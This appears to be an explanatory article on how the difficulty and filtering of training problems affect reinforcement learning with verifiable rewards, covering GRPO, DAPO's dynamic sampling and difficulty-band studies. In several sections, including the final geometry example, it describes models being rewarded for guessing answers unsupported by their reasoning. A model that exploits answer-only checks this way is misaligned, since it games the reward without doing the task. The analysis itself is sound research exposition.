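# How the difficulty and mix of training problems shape what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches

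## How a set of problems becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the right ones become more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, code and other work with a definite answer. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions.

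The name dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for this later part of training. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict people's preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), who helped coin the term, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use such training successfully and says the rest of the industry followed soon after.

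An RLVR training set contains questions and a way to check answers. It does not need worked solutions, because the model learns from text it generates itself. The problems therefore influence the model indirectly, by determining which of its attempts earn a reward.

### One training step

A step starts from a prompt, which is the text of one problem. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each one at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different attempt every time. A complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt in one step form a group. Groups of 8 or 16 rollouts are common.

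A program called the verifier then issues the reward. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. By convention, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, a short pattern-matching rule extracts the number, and the verifier compares it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, such as checking that a function returns the correct Fibonacci numbers for several known inputs. A single failed test often means a reward of 0, though some set-ups give partial credit.

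The rewards then have to become instructions for changing the model. The common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with groups of 64 and with a learned reward model still doing the scoring. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. The optimizer, which updates the model's parameters, then makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage of zero has no effect in either direction. GRPO also limits how far one step can shift the probabilities and, in its original form, adds a penalty (the KL term)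 for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

In practice, each training step combines the gradients from many prompts into one update. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

### Eight rollouts, worked through

Suppose that one rollout in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The passing rollout lies 0.875 above the mean and each failure 0.125 below it, and the standard deviation comes to 0.331. Dividing gives the pass an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. An implementation that divided by seven would get +2.47 and −0.35, with the same pattern.)

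With right-or-wrong rewards, the rollouts in a group can have only two advantage values, and *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives a formula for each. If k of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets √((8−k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(8−k)).

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
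| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column follows from the two formulas. The advantages of the k passes sum to k × √((8−k)/k), which simplifies to √(k(8−k)). The advantages of the failures sum to the same amount with the opposite sign, so the total in absolute value is 2√(k(8−k)). In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for any group size and conclude that prompts of medium difficulty dominate the updates.

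A problem solved in half its rollouts has the largest total in the table, 8.00 against 5.29 for a problem solved once in eight. But the individual rollouts with the most weight are lone passes and lone failures. When only one rollout in eight passes, it gets 2.65 times the weight of a pass in an evenly split group, whether it came from sound reasoning or from luck. When seven pass, the one failure gets a weight of −2.65.

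*Harder Is Better* (2026) shows that summed advantages are an upper bound on how much the model changes and a good approximation of it, with a peak at a pass rate of one half. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact result. When k of a prompt's eight rollouts pass, the update from that prompt equals √(k(8−k))/8 times the difference between the average direction that favours the passing rollouts and the average direction that favours the failing ones. The multiplier is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for one pass in eight. It doesn't measure how much the passes and failures differ, so the claim that a half-solved prompt moves the model most holds when comparing prompts whose passes and failures differ to a similar degree. The equation also applies only to the first step on fresh rollouts, and it leaves out the KL term and the limit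 on step size.

GRPO gives more weight to half-solved problems than to very easy or very hard ones. Its critics say that dividing by the standard deviation still gives those extremes too much weight, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Without the division, Bay and Yearick's multiplier is squared, so a problem solved once in eight attempts gets 0.11 against 0.25 for one solved half the time, or 44% as much weight. With the division, it gets 66% as much. Lambert worries that Dr. GRPO reduces the weight on problems where just one sample finds the answer, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

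### When the whole group agrees

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Such a prompt is called a zero-variance prompt, and its rollouts take as much computing time as any others.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a prompt without one correct rollout also contributes no gradient under several algorithms related to GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 190 problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. Their advantages vanished, so the KL term dominated and training did little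 except keep the model near its starting point.

If each rollout passes with probability p, all eight rollouts in a group pass with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1−p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is therefore 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. This is about 8% at p = 0.01, 57% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 90% of the time also gives a mixed group 57% of the time. Larger groups help when p is near 0 or 1. With 64 rollouts, a problem at p = 0.01 gives a mixed group 47% of the time, but the rollouts take eight times as much compute.

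Bay and Yearick applied the same arithmetic to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of prompts would give no signal in a given step. With groups of 64, 17% still would. They checked the formula by drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts and got 43%. These figures describe one fixed model rather than a training run, but they give a sense of the waste that leads many developers to filter their problems before or during training.

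### Pass rate belongs to a model and a problem together

The quantity p is called the pass rate, and it is the usual measure of difficulty in this field. Unlike difficulty in the everyday sense, it depends on the model as well as the problem. A small model may solve a textbook exercise one time in fifty and a larger one every time, and a different prompt format or sampling temperature can shift either model's rate. "Hard problems" in an RLVR experiment are therefore problems that one particular model seldom solved at one particular time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) defines a prompt's difficulty in terms of the current model's expected reward at the current step.

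The true pass rate has to be estimated, and eight attempts give only a coarse estimate. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% gets no passes in 43% of groups of eight, so it can count as a zero-variance prompt in one step and a useful one in the next. Even 512 attempts leave some doubt, since a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries on average has a 60% chance of getting no passes.

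Training changes the pass rates of the problems, as it is meant to. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with eight rollouts per problem. The combined weight of problems that the model solved in seven or eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end most of the effort went to problems it had nearly or wholly mastered. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* reports that as failures become rarer, most advantages shrink towards zero, while those of the remaining failures become increasingly negative.

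When a model starts out failing, the drift can go the other way and produce more signal. In an experiment in *Selective Rollout* (2026) on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the share of zero-variance groups swung between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next, averaged 42%, and drifted slowly downward. The paper attributes the decline to groups that had once failed entirely and now contained some successes. Training on other problems can also help a model solve problems that give no gradient. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) followed prompts whose whole group had failed at an early checkpoint and found that a model trained with GRPO slowly learned to solve some of them. Difficulty ratings made at the start of training therefore soon go out of date, since problems can gain or lose signal as the model learns.

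Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for one problem is the pass rate p. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it equals 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score averages this over the benchmark's problems. A problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large k is closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

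RLVR reliably raises pass@1, but its effect on pass@k is contested. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many attempts but not pass@k, and interpreted this as the promotion of correct answers that the model could already produce. In the 20-epoch run of Chen and colleagues, pass@1 on two hard mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They caution against concluding that the model learned nothing new. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were, and the average shows only the net change.

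### Which attempts the reward strengthens

The verifier checks a rollout's outcome. For a mathematics problem, it marks the rollout correct if the final answer matches the stored one, and Lambert describes the extraction rule as working "regardless of how the model arrived at it". GRPO then gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so when the answer is right, it gives the same reinforcement to a decisive insight, a pointless detour and an error that happened to cancel out.

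Training strengthens whatever the passing rollouts have more of than the failing ones. This follows from Bay and Yearick's identity, in which the update points from the average failure towards the average pass. The same algorithm and verifier can therefore strengthen a habit on one problem and weaken it on another. In a made-up example, four of eight rollouts on each problem end by checking their own result. On the first problem, three of the checked rollouts pass and one of the unchecked ones does. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the checked rollouts total +2, the unchecked ones total −2, and the model moves towards checking. On an easier problem, all eight pass, and the update neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. On a third problem, checking runs past a length limit, the verifier finds no answer in three of the four checked rollouts, and the model moves towards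 leaving out the check.

Behaviour that the model does not sample gets no direct reward, however good it might have been. Yu and colleagues show that its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to the rollouts that did occur. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a group of rollouts updates the model without containing a rare correct method. If half of all rollouts on a problem pass, and one pass in ten uses the rare method, this probability is 66% for a group of eight. It is 45% for groups of two, which more often give no update at all, and 19% for groups of 32, which usually include the rare method. At practical group sizes, the common way of getting a problem right tends to become more likely at the expense of the rare way.

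The choice of problems for RLVR determines how much signal each training step carries. It also determines which attempts pass and which fail, and that contrast determines the habits the model picks up along with its skill. Four such habits recur in the experiments. Guessing means giving an answer that the written reasoning does not support. Giving up means ending an attempt early without a serious try. Persisting means reasoning at greater length, with checks and fresh starts. Specializing means getting better at the kind of task in the training set, with little benefit, or even some harm, on other tasks. Each of the four can raise the reward on some set of problems, so you can't tell from a rising training score which one the model is learning. That takes other measurements, such as pass@k, answer length, the soundness of the reasoning, or results on tasks outside the training set.

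## Removing problems that are always or never solved

Developers can filter out zero-variance prompts before training (offline) or during it (online). In offline filtering, a fixed model attempts every problem several times, and the developer deletes the problems whose pass rates fall outside a chosen range. Online filtering uses the rollouts the current model has just generated, so the selection changes as the model improves.

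The best-known online filter is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced as part of an open system for large-scale RLVR. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong built the system after their results with plain GRPO fell far short of those DeepSeek had published.

### How dynamic sampling fills a batch

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, which had so far learned only to predict text, on about 17,000 competition problems. Each batch had 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. As training went on, the model solved more and more prompts in all 16 rollouts. Those prompts carried no signal, so the average gradient over the batch became smaller and noisier.

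Dynamic sampling changes how the batch is filled:

1. Draw a set of prompts from the training data.
2. Generate 16 rollouts for each prompt with the current model, and let the verifier mark them.
3. Drop every group with 0 or 16 passes, and put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full batch, go back to step 1 and draw more prompts.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

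Suppose 40% of prompts are zero-variance. An ordinary batch of 512 then contains about 307 useful groups. With dynamic sampling, all 512 groups are useful, but the model has to attempt about 853 prompts to produce them. The dropped prompts stay in the training data, so a problem that the model never solves early on can come back once the model has started to solve it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this procedure biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty. When every prompt has the same group size, hard prompts usually produce no passes, and the filter discards them. But GRPO has this bias with or without the filter. A problem with a pass rate of 1% gives a mixed group of 16 only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, every rollout gets the same reward, and because DAPO has no KL term, the group would add nothing to the gradient even if it were kept. The filter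 increases the number of useful groups per update without changing their mix of difficulties. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes giving hard prompts more rollouts, which developers can combine with dynamic sampling.

### What the filter added in DAPO

The team added its changes to GRPO one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. Ignoring answers that ran past the length limit raised the score to 36%, and allowing larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens raised it to 38%. A gradual penalty for overlong answers then brought it to 41%, and weighting every token equally brought it to 42%. Dynamic sampling, added last, produced the largest gain and raised the score to 50%. DeepSeek's comparable model had scored 47%.

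Because the filter was added last, the eight-point gain measures its effect on a run that already had the other four changes. A different order might have divided the 20 points differently. On 30 problems, eight points are an average of 2.4 more problems solved. The table gives one score per configuration, with no range across repeated training runs. *DAPO* also reports that, in a baseline setting, the filtered run reached the same performance faster, which doesn't show whether filtering makes the final model better.

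During training, the model also began to check and revise its own reasoning, which it had almost never done early on. *DAPO* doesn't connect this behavior to the filter, and the ablation measured only accuracy.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses used more compute without improving accuracy. However, the procedure it describes can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the incorrect ones. DAPO's filter instead keeps or drops each group as a whole, so this result is weak evidence against it.

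### What a usable prompt costs

Filtering moves the waste from one place to another. The updates no longer include empty groups, but the model still has to generate them before the filter can drop them. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, derive the cost of sampling one prompt until it has produced at least one pass and one failure. If the first rollout passes, which happens with probability p, the model needs 1/(1−p) more rollouts on average to get a failure. If the first one fails, it needs 1/p more to get a pass. Combining the two cases gives

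expected number of rollouts = 1/(p(1−p)) − 1

This total, which includes the first rollout, is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at a pass rate of 10%.

The formula applies when the model keeps trying the same prompt, whereas DAPO's algorithm moves on to others. If every prompt in a pool has the same pass rate, the average number of responses DAPO needs to get one usable group is 16 divided by the chance that a group is mixed.

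| Pass rate | Rollouts until one pass and one failure | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Rollouts per usable group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | almost 100% | 16 |
| 25% | 4.3 | 99% | 16.2 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 81% | 19.6 |
| 5% | 20.1 | 56% | 28.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 108 |

The same figures hold for easy problems, with a 90% pass rate in place of 10%, and so on. The filter adds little to the compute needed for each group at pass rates down to about 10%, but the compute rises quickly below that.

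If the model always or never solves a share s of the prompts, those prompts give no signal, and it has to attempt 1/(1−s) times as many prompts to fill a batch with useful ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35% of prompts had no correct rollout in training runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Those prompts alone imply a factor of about 1.5. In a GRPO run by Xu and Ding with Qwen3-8B, the share of rollouts in zero-variance groups, where every rollout gets the same reward, rose from about 60% to over 80%. Refilling those batches would have taken about 2.5 times as many prompts at first and more than five times as many by the end.

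Training curves can hide the extra work of dynamic sampling. *DAPO* reports that it overtook DeepSeek's model in half as many training steps, but each of those steps is an update. Xu and Ding point out that results for dynamic sampling usually count updates, and that the number of sampling rounds can be several times higher. *DAPO* does report that total training time hardly changed. In a system that waits for every rollout to finish, a few very long answers take up most of the generation time, and extra prompts can run alongside them. This benefit depends on the hardware set-up, and the extra tokens still require compute.

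Another option is to choose the prompts before generating any rollouts. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate v of each prompt's pass rate and draw prompts with a weight of √(v(1−v)) + 0.05. A prompt solved half the time has a weight of 0.55, and one that is always or never solved has a weight of 0.05, so the model still sees the second kind, but one eleventh as often. They also use v, instead of the group's average, as the baseline for the advantage, and generate only one rollout per prompt. Their model beat GRPO by 3.4 points on majority votes over 32 attempts (63.8% against 60.4%), but by only 0.3 points on the average accuracy of a single attempt. Because the whole algorithm differs between the two, the comparison can't show how much the choice of prompts contributed.

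### Narrower bands

If prompts that the model solves about half the time give the largest updates, a developer might drop those it almost always or almost never solves. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried several ranges of pass rates around one half.

They justify the idea using the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is p(1−p) for a prompt with pass rate p. They consider training that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. For each prompt, they derive that the divergence between the initial model and the optimal solution to this objective is at least p(1−p)/(2β²). This bound is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1 and largest at one half, so the model should have the most left to learn from prompts it solves half the time.

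The derivation relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large. The exact divergence is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. With β = 1 and p = 0.5 it equals 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With β = 0.1 it is 6.7 for a problem solved one time in ten and 4.3 for a problem solved half the time, so by this measure the model has more left to learn from the harder problem. RLVR runs commonly use an even smaller β, or none. The size of GRPO's updates is a stronger argument for the middle band, because it does peak near p = 0.5, but it measures how much the model moves in one step rather than how much it can eventually learn.

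Bae and colleagues first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 1,100 worked solutions, then ran GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. Without a filter, the model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Dropping only the zero-variance prompts gave 27.3%, and keeping only prompts with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave just over 30%. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 did no better and needed so many extra rollouts that training took longer. Offline filtering gained at most 2.1 points over plain GRPO, probably in part because difficulty ratings made before training go out of date. Bae and colleagues found that the batches selected by an online filter stayed about equally difficult for the current model throughout training, while later batches were harder for the original model.

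Filters that cut off only the easy end or only the hard end scored between 24.9% and 25.9%, worse than no filter. This may be partly because a filter that drops prompts with pass rates above 0.6 but keeps the never-solved ones will fill some of the vacated places with never-solved prompts. The theory doesn't explain why removing only the never-solved prompts also lowered the score, even though doing so left more useful groups in each batch.

 

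Differences of about one point on a single small model may be due to chance, and so may the one-point gain from dropping zero-variance prompts.

In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) favour hard problems by sampling eight rollouts per prompt and training only on prompts with one to four passes. They also permanently remove a prompt once its pass rate exceeds 0.8, which means seven or eight passes. A single lucky group of rollouts can therefore remove a problem that the model still often fails. For example, a problem with a true pass rate of 60% gets at least seven passes in about 11% of groups.

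With Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 63.0% on six benchmarks, against 61.8% for DAPO and 60.3% for GRPO. They say that the stricter threshold helped significantly compared with dropping only zero-variance prompts. But the method also replaces GRPO's loss function, so comparing these averages doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. The result also doesn't contradict Bae and colleagues' experiments, where one-sided filters did poorly, because the filters that removed easy prompts kept the never-solved ones. Dropping easy problems can also change the length of the model's answers, which a later section discusses.

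### Does filtering help at equal cost?

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.86 between the share of never-solved prompts and relative test performance, calculated across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. A better model leaves fewer problems unsolved, so this correlation would appear even if never-solved prompts did no harm. They did not add or remove prompts in this comparison to test the effect. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

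In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance, repeated the training with dozens of random seeds, and gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including tokens in any groups that the method threw away.

Their filter predicts difficulty before the model generates anything. At each step it draws 24 candidate prompts, and a simple regression on the model's internal activations predicts how likely the model is to solve each one. Training uses the six candidates with predictions closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random. As a control, they picked eight of the same 24 at random.

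At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points, though Singh and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison. The main gains also appeared with fresh seeds and on 1,543 unseen problems, but not with the random control. The filter helped when the model was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, and this rule correctly predicted the results of five of six preregistered tests. A filter at one half may therefore not be worth adding when the model can already solve most of the candidates.

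Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter's result, and the filter's gains came early in training. Both findings suggest that much of the benefit is faster learning, which a developer could get more easily by tuning the optimizer. The study used far smaller models and much shorter training runs than DAPO, so its results don't rule out a larger effect at scale. They do show that a filter's gains are hard to interpret unless the baseline is well tuned.

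### Signal in the discarded prompts

The zero-variance prompts that filtering removes lack signal partly because of how GRPO samples and scores them. If a model solves a problem 97% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains no failures 61% of the time. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make these rare failures easier to sample.

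Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. For each of those 2,147 problems, the researchers took one failed attempt and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each point and chose the one from which it reached a correct answer closest to half the time. The training prompt was the problem followed by the failed attempt up to that point.

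Ordinary RLVR on those 2,147 problems raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to only 40.7%. Adding the beginnings of failed attempts to the problems raised it to 44.5%. Training on the same number of new problems, which the model solved about half the time, gave 44.0%. In this experiment, changing the starting point of problems that a filter would usually discard improved the score about as much as collecting new ones.

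Training with this method also made the model better at recovering from a wrong start but slightly worse at following a correct one. Adding the remaining, less often solved MATH problems to the training set lowered the average to 42.3%. The method needs at least one failed attempt at a problem, so it can't use the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues give extra rollouts to prompts that the model has not solved. Their method starts with eight rollouts per prompt and, if all of them fail, generates two more at a time until one passes or the shared budget runs out. This raised the proportion of prompts with at least one pass by 26%.

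If a group's rollouts still all pass or all fail, they replace the group's average with an estimate that can't reach 0 or 1, namely (passes + 1)/(rollouts + 2). After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so every failure falls below it and gets a negative advantage. After eight passes it is 0.9, so every pass gets a positive advantage. The gradient is no longer zero, but it doesn't compare good attempts with bad ones. Eight failures make everything the model tried less likely without identifying a better approach, and eight passes reinforce whatever those rollouts have in common, including useless habits. The full method cut training compute by almost half with slightly better accuracy, but it also discarded many failed rollouts from other prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the new advantages helped.

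### What a pass rate can't detect

Because the verifier checks only the answer, a pass rate doesn't distinguish solving from guessing. If a multiple-choice question with four options is far beyond the model's ability, blind guessing still gives a pass rate of 25%. By the formula for mixed groups, eight guesses contain at least one pass and one failure 90% of the time, and 16 guesses do so 99% of the time. Dynamic sampling therefore usually keeps the question, even though the model can't solve it.

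Narrower bands don't reliably remove the guessable question either, because its pass rate can look like that of a moderately hard one. With 16 rollouts, a band from 0.2 to 0.8 keeps the question about 60% of the time, and a band from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps it 37% of the time. The rule in *ReNCE*, which accepts one to four passes out of eight, keeps it 87% of the time.

Keeping a hard four-option multiple-choice question doesn't automatically teach the model to guess. If the model guesses in some rollouts and reasons in others, and both succeed 25% of the time, training favours neither on average. The update mostly makes that question's correct letter more likely, which doesn't help on other questions. Training favours guessing when reasoning succeeds less often than chance, for example 15% of the time. This can happen when the model reasons its way to a tempting wrong option or runs out of tokens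 before answering. On an easier question, where reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, the same reward favours reasoning.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds extra weight to rare correct answers on the hard prompts that dynamic sampling keeps. This helps when the answers came from sound reasoning, but it also gives extra weight to lucky guesses.

The format of the answer greatly affects how often a guess passes. *DAPO* converted its problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, a problem with the answer 11 − 2√6 was changed to give the form k − m√n and ask for k + m + n, which is 19. The conversion was meant to make checking reliable, but it also makes guessing harder. If a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, a group of 16 guesses contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, so dynamic sampling will nearly always drop the prompt.

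A developer can also test for guessing directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to the technical report, a model guesses the answer without any written reasoning, and the developers remove the prompt if it is right within eight attempts. They also exclude all multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time, so the guessing test would remove nearly all the multiple-choice questions that a pass-rate filter keeps. It would miss questions that a model can answer with a little superficial work instead of the intended reasoning, such as substituting each option into an equation until one fits.

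## Training on only easy, only medium or only hard problems

The effect of filtering a set of problems depends on which problems remain. To isolate what each difficulty level teaches, researchers can train a separate copy of a model on each level. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes such an experiment on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Before training, the model attempted every problem eight times. Problems it solved every time counted as easy, those it solved some of the time as medium, and those it never solved as hard.

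The researchers then ran GRPO on each set, with groups of eight rollouts and the same total number of rollouts per run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLVR) | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
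| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Of the three difficulty levels, medium problems gave the highest average score on every model and hard problems gave the lowest. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only hard problems slightly lowered its average score.

The evidence that training on medium problems beats training on the full data is weaker. The lead is 0.45 points on the smaller Qwen model and about one point on the larger, with one score per configuration. Elsewhere the paper gives the smaller model's full-data average as 36.67 instead of 37.63, and its AMC score as 41.0 instead of 50.8 (AMC is an American school competition, easier than AIME). The two averages are for the same set-up, yet they differ by about one point, which is more than the smaller model's lead. The DeepSeek-Math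 results provide little evidence on this comparison, because no training set raised that model's average.

The paper also defines "medium" in two ways. Its appendix excludes problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, while the formula in its main text includes them. Under the formula, the medium row covers both easy and medium problems, which would fit the paper's statement that easy plus medium did best and outperformed the full data. Under either definition, dropping the never-solved problems did not hurt performance.

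In a more telling series of runs, the researchers varied how many times the model had to fail a problem for it to count as hard. Training the larger Qwen model on problems it had failed in one attempt gave an average of 42.0. Requiring two failures lowered this to 39.2, four to 37.7 and eight to 35.4. The smaller model's average also fell with each increase, from 34.0 to 31.9. The researchers also trained on problems solved at least once in two attempts, then extended the set to those solved at least once in four and in eight. The larger model's average rose from 44.4 to 44.7 and then 47.6. Training therefore seems to benefit from problems the model solves occasionally, but to suffer from those it almost never solves.

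### One problem at a time

The researchers next picked ten problems from each level and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each problem. They filled every batch with copies of that problem, so the model attempted it about a thousand times in each step. Their published scores, averaged over the same five benchmarks, are below. The average before training was 31.1.

| Level of the single problem | Average of ten runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
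|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

Training on easy problems and training on medium problems gave nearly the same results here. The two groups' pass rates at the start of training also overlapped, at 70% to 88% for the easy problems and 59% to 81% for the medium ones. Results varied much more among the hard problems. The model never earned a reward on three of the ten, and training on them left its scores roughly unchanged. It learned to solve the other seven almost every time. Training on four of those seven raised its scores on both AMC and MATH-500 (500 test problems from MATH), and training on the other three lowered both. In the worst case, the model reached a 100% pass rate on its training problem while its MATH-500 score fell from 64% to 48%.

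The best of all 30 runs also used a problem labeled hard, but it was probably a medium problem that had been mislabeled. Its pass rate was already 43% when training began, while the other nine hard problems started between 0% and 2%. A problem with a true pass rate of 43% fails eight times in a row about 1% of the time, so among thousands of problems a few will be labeled hard by chance.

Other work confirms that such labels are fragile. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of hard prompts that an earlier paper had singled out, and found that changing the rule for combining the measurements increased the set from 74 prompts to 228. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which also trains a separate model on each difficulty band of MATH, estimates accuracy from 64 responses per problem, so a problem solved 43% of the time has practically no chance of appearing unsolved.

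In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single geometry problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. An algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail did about as well, and most of the other single problems they tried added roughly 30 percentage points. The model almost never earned a reward on the two least effective problems. One had a wrong stored answer and added 18 points, and the other was too difficult and added nine.

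These gains are far larger than those in the difficulty study, where a single easy problem raised the MATH-500 score by about two points on average. Much of the gap comes from different starting points. Before any training, the same model scores 36% in Wang, Yang and colleagues' evaluation and about 65% in the difficulty study. Training on one of the 2025 problems brought the score to 64% after only 20 steps, too few for the model to have learned much new mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to format, because the untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the form the verifier expects. They found the same for training on the full set. Rewarding more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score to 63%.

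Format explains only part of the improvement. Training on the wind problem brought the score to about 74% after nearly 1,900 steps, and accuracy on other problems kept improving long after the model had mastered it. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. This suggests that one problem can reinforce a general way of working, including a bad one if the problem is bad.

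### How a lucky success becomes a habit

The most troubling example in the difficulty study is a geometry problem whose figure shows two parallel lines, an angle of 130° and a right angle. The correct answer is 40, and the rewarded rollout contained only that boxed answer. A model can get 40 by subtracting 90 from 130 without working out how the angles relate.

The verifier accepted the bare answer, and GRPO reinforced it. When only one rollout in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, and in a rollout this short nearly all of that weight falls on the bare answer. The next batch contained more bare answers, so more of them passed.

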